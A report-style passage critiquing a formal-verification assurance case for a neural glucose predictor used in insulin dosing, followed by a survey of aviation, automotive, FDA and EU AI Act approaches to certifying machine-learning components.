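| Rule | Glucose inputs (mg/dL) | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive forecasts differ by at most 20 | 130–180 | Proved | Proved |
| Consecutive forecasts differ by at most 20 | 109–180 | Proved | Proved after 16 days |
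| After insulin at the start of the hour, last forecast is at most 230 | 212–230 | Violated | Proved |
| After insulin at the end of the hour, last forecast is at most 230 | 211–220 | Proved | Proved |
| After insulin at the end of the hour, last forecast is below 220 | 212–222 | Proved | Violated |
| After a meal, last forecast is above 210 | 180 | Violated | Proved |
| After a meal, last forecast is above 200 | 180 | Proved | Proved |
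| After a meal, last forecast is above 200 | 180–183 | Violated | Proved |

These proofs support the safety claim only weakly. A predictor that ignored insulin and repeated the latest reading would satisfy both rules with a limit of 230, because none of the allowed readings exceeds 230. Widening the meal rule's range by just 3 mg/dL made the small network violate the rule, and glucose sensors often have larger errors. None of the published checks covers low glucose, where a wrong dose is most dangerous. Low readings made up only 0.11 percent of the data and high ones 0.14 percent, so the small test error is also weak evidence of accuracy on either.

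Several of the formulas do not match the facts they are meant to express. Glucose should rise after a meal, but the formula requires only that it change, so a forecast of falling glucose would pass. The rule on consecutive forecasts does not limit the jump from the last reading to the first forecast. The same formula is used for two different facts, that insulin acts after a delay and that its level in the blood peaks at a certain time, although the network does not predict insulin levels. That formula requires the first five forecasts after a large dose to be outside the normal range and the sixth to be inside it, so a correct forecast for a patient who stays at 120 mg/dL would break it.

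The list of requirements for the controller has similar problems. One item says that the controller gives additional insulin while glucose is below a target. This is almost certainly a slip, but a controller that obeyed it would cause the hazard that the case begins with. Another item requires glucose always to be between 70 and 180 mg/dL, whereas the treatment target that Bagheri and colleagues cite is more than 70 percent of the time in that range.

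Bagheri and colleagues treat as justified their claim that the formulas match the requirements exactly. This is the weakest step of the argument, and better verification would not fix it. The case is still useful because its argument is detailed enough for a reader to find the errors. A stronger version could replace the insulin formulas with Kushner and colleagues' pairwise rule, which compares forecasts at two doses, and use a network designed to guarantee that rule. It would then need separate evidence that the predicted effect of insulin is the right size.

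### What aviation regulators ask for

No major regulation or standard for aircraft, cars, medical devices or AI in general requires a formal proof of a learned predictor's behaviour. EASA comes closest, in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, from March 2024. The paper is guidance and not law. It lists objectives for a developer and the evidence that EASA expects for each:

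| Objective | Expected evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirements are right | Experts review the operating conditions and their ranges |
| The trained model meets its requirements | Tests that cover every requirement |
| Small input disturbances do not upset the model | Test cases across the whole operating domain, including its edges |
| The model is robust in adverse conditions | Tests, possibly with formal methods, which EASA calls promising but so far limited to local checks |
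| Converting the model for use on the aircraft has not changed its properties | Specific methods, such as formal methods, which EASA expects to be necessary |

The last objective comes closest to requiring proof, but formal methods are only an example there, and elsewhere the paper suggests that a developer could run the same test data through both versions and compare the results. The objective also covers only the conversion, so an exact copy of a network that breaks the insulin rule would meet it.

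EASA had already studied formal methods with the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace. Their April 2023 report, summarised in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, applied these methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The project showed that the methods can provide evidence about stability, robustness and intended behaviour. The report does not recommend a particular method, and EASA concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of verifiers for aircraft collision avoidance, which likewise found that no tool was both complete and scalable.

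Regulators are starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. Aviation grades software from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, through D, where it would be minor, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from levels A and B. A draft international standard, ED-324, covers only levels C and D. Its working group planned to publish it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE (2026), the European body developing it, still listed it as under development in an annual report published that June.

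The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead works through individual applications. It wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how well the data cover the domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much. A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

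EASA is still changing its rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of the *Concept Paper* (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. In September, EASA still described both documents as proposals.

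### Road vehicles, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Three standards address the safety of road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. It recommends, but does not require, formal verification of software at the two highest of its four risk levels. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, for example because a vision system misclassifies an unusual scene. UL 4600 describes what an assurance case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. In 2023, Bagheri and colleagues found that UL 4600 was the only one of the three that evaluated machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024.

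The US Food and Drug Administration suggests that makers of infusion pumps submit an assurance case with their applications. In its guidance on artificial pancreas systems, the agency asks for accurate sensor readings and safe doses, and its most important requirement is that the device must not make low or high glucose more frequent or severe. This applies to the whole device, so a proof about the predictor alone could not show that the requirement is met. Under the agency's guidance since 2024, manufacturers can also describe planned changes to an AI model, and how they will test them, in the original application. If the agency approves the plan, they can retrain the model within the plan's limits without applying again.

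Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Levy and Perl point out that the Act sets neither a numerical level of acceptable risk nor a technical method for verifying it. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

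### Verified predictors in actual use

It is hard to find a safety-critical neural network in service whose maker has published a proof that it meets its specification. The ACAS Xu networks, which researchers have often verified, come from an early prototype. The bearing-life estimator is closer to practical use, but its monotonicity rules apply only around chosen data points.

Collins Aerospace has made the most progress with the FAA, on a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose a level D function because the pilot makes the final decision. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA formally agreed on how Collins could show that the network meets the regulations. The evidence they describe is the network's design, training data and test results, and they do not mention a formal proof.

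Some predictors in use are simple enough not to need a verifier. Bagheri and colleagues report that Control-IQ, a commercial insulin-dosing system, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead with linear regression. If such a formula includes insulin, anyone who can see it can check the insulin rule from the sign of one coefficient. The most widespread guarantees on large models probably come from services that force a language model's output to follow a JSON schema, and they cover only the format of the answer.
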